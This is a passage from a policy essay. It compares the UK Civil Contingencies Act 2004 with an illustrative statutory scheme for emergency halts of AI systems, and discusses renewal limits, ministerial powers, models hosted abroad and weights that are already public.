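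| | Civil Contingencies Act | Illustrative AI scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | Both Houses, within seven days after ministers present the regulations | The committee, within 48 hours |
| If nobody approves | The regulations lapse | The halt lapses |
| Longest period before renewal | 30 days | 16 days, then 60 days for each full vote |
| Limit on renewal | None; ministers can make new regulations | Two full votes |
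| If Parliament is away | It must return within five days | The committee meets, and parliament returns for the full vote |
| Early end | Both Houses can end or amend the regulations | Simple majority of the full parliament |

These time limits compare well with those in the current AI bills, but the weak point is unlimited renewal. In the committee debate transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2003), one speaker accepted the seven-day rule but objected to repeated extensions. The speaker wanted the government to seek an ordinary act of Parliament after the first period, as it had done after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

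Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an act of Parliament can, including confiscate property "with or without compensation". An emergency includes a threat of serious damage to human welfare through disrupted communications, health services or supplies of money and energy. If an AI system were disabling hospitals, a minister could probably already use the act to shut down a British data centre, and arguably to seize a model's weights. But the regulations cannot ban strikes, impose military service or amend the Human Rights Act.

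This partly conflicts with a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which Whittaker summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The report concludes that the government lacks the powers to intervene properly in an AI crisis. It is right about dangers that have not yet threatened serious damage, such as a stolen model that nobody has used. For an attack on hospitals, the bigger gaps are in preparation, because ministers may have the authority to order a shutdown without knowing which company to call or whether it can comply.

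The act may also be too powerful for governments to use comfortably. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* notes that ministers could have used it during the pandemic but chose new legislation, the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in less than a week. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* says the act's powers are widely regarded as inadequate for war. In the year the act passed, Britain also stopped maintaining its War Book, which set out in detail what each department should do when war came. The drills in the illustrative scheme would serve a similar purpose for AI.

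The UK government's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views* has opened the whole act to review. If Britain passed a narrow AI statute, it would have to amend the 2004 act too. Otherwise a minister could avoid the AI statute's 48-hour deadline by using the broader 2004 act, which allows about a week before Parliament has to approve anything.

### Models abroad and weights already public

No version of the scheme can halt a model on servers in another country. A British or German minister could order local companies to stop offering it and ask network operators to block it, but determined users would get around the block, and neither measure would affect an attacker abroad. The minister could protect the attacker's targets, for instance by disconnecting a hospital from the internet, and ask the other government for help.

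A national scheme would therefore reach far more developers in some countries than in others, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. A German scheme would mainly apply to data centres and to companies that use foreign models. Leaving China aside, the United States has the most developers within its reach, but its constitution forbids the committee's vote.

A national training halt has the same problem, since a developer can train elsewhere or a foreign competitor can carry on. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore design their pause as a global regime, with checks at the few points through which advanced chips must pass. Chatham House (2026) doubts that governments will agree on anything similar soon, arguing that the politics of AI make coordination close to impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advises states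 and companies to prepare for a crisis and plan how they would use the aftermath to reach agreement. A scheme with published triggers and time limits could help a little, since another government would know what kind of order it was being asked to match and when it would end.

An order to the developer is pointless once the weights are on the internet. The minister could tell websites to remove the files and data centres to stop running them. This would slow down casual users and reach the larger servers, but people with their own copies could keep using them. To succeed, a halt would have to cover every operator in the country, and the copies would still be in circulation when the 136-day limit expired. Only the measure that postpones publication deals with this danger, and the minister would have to use it before the files go online.
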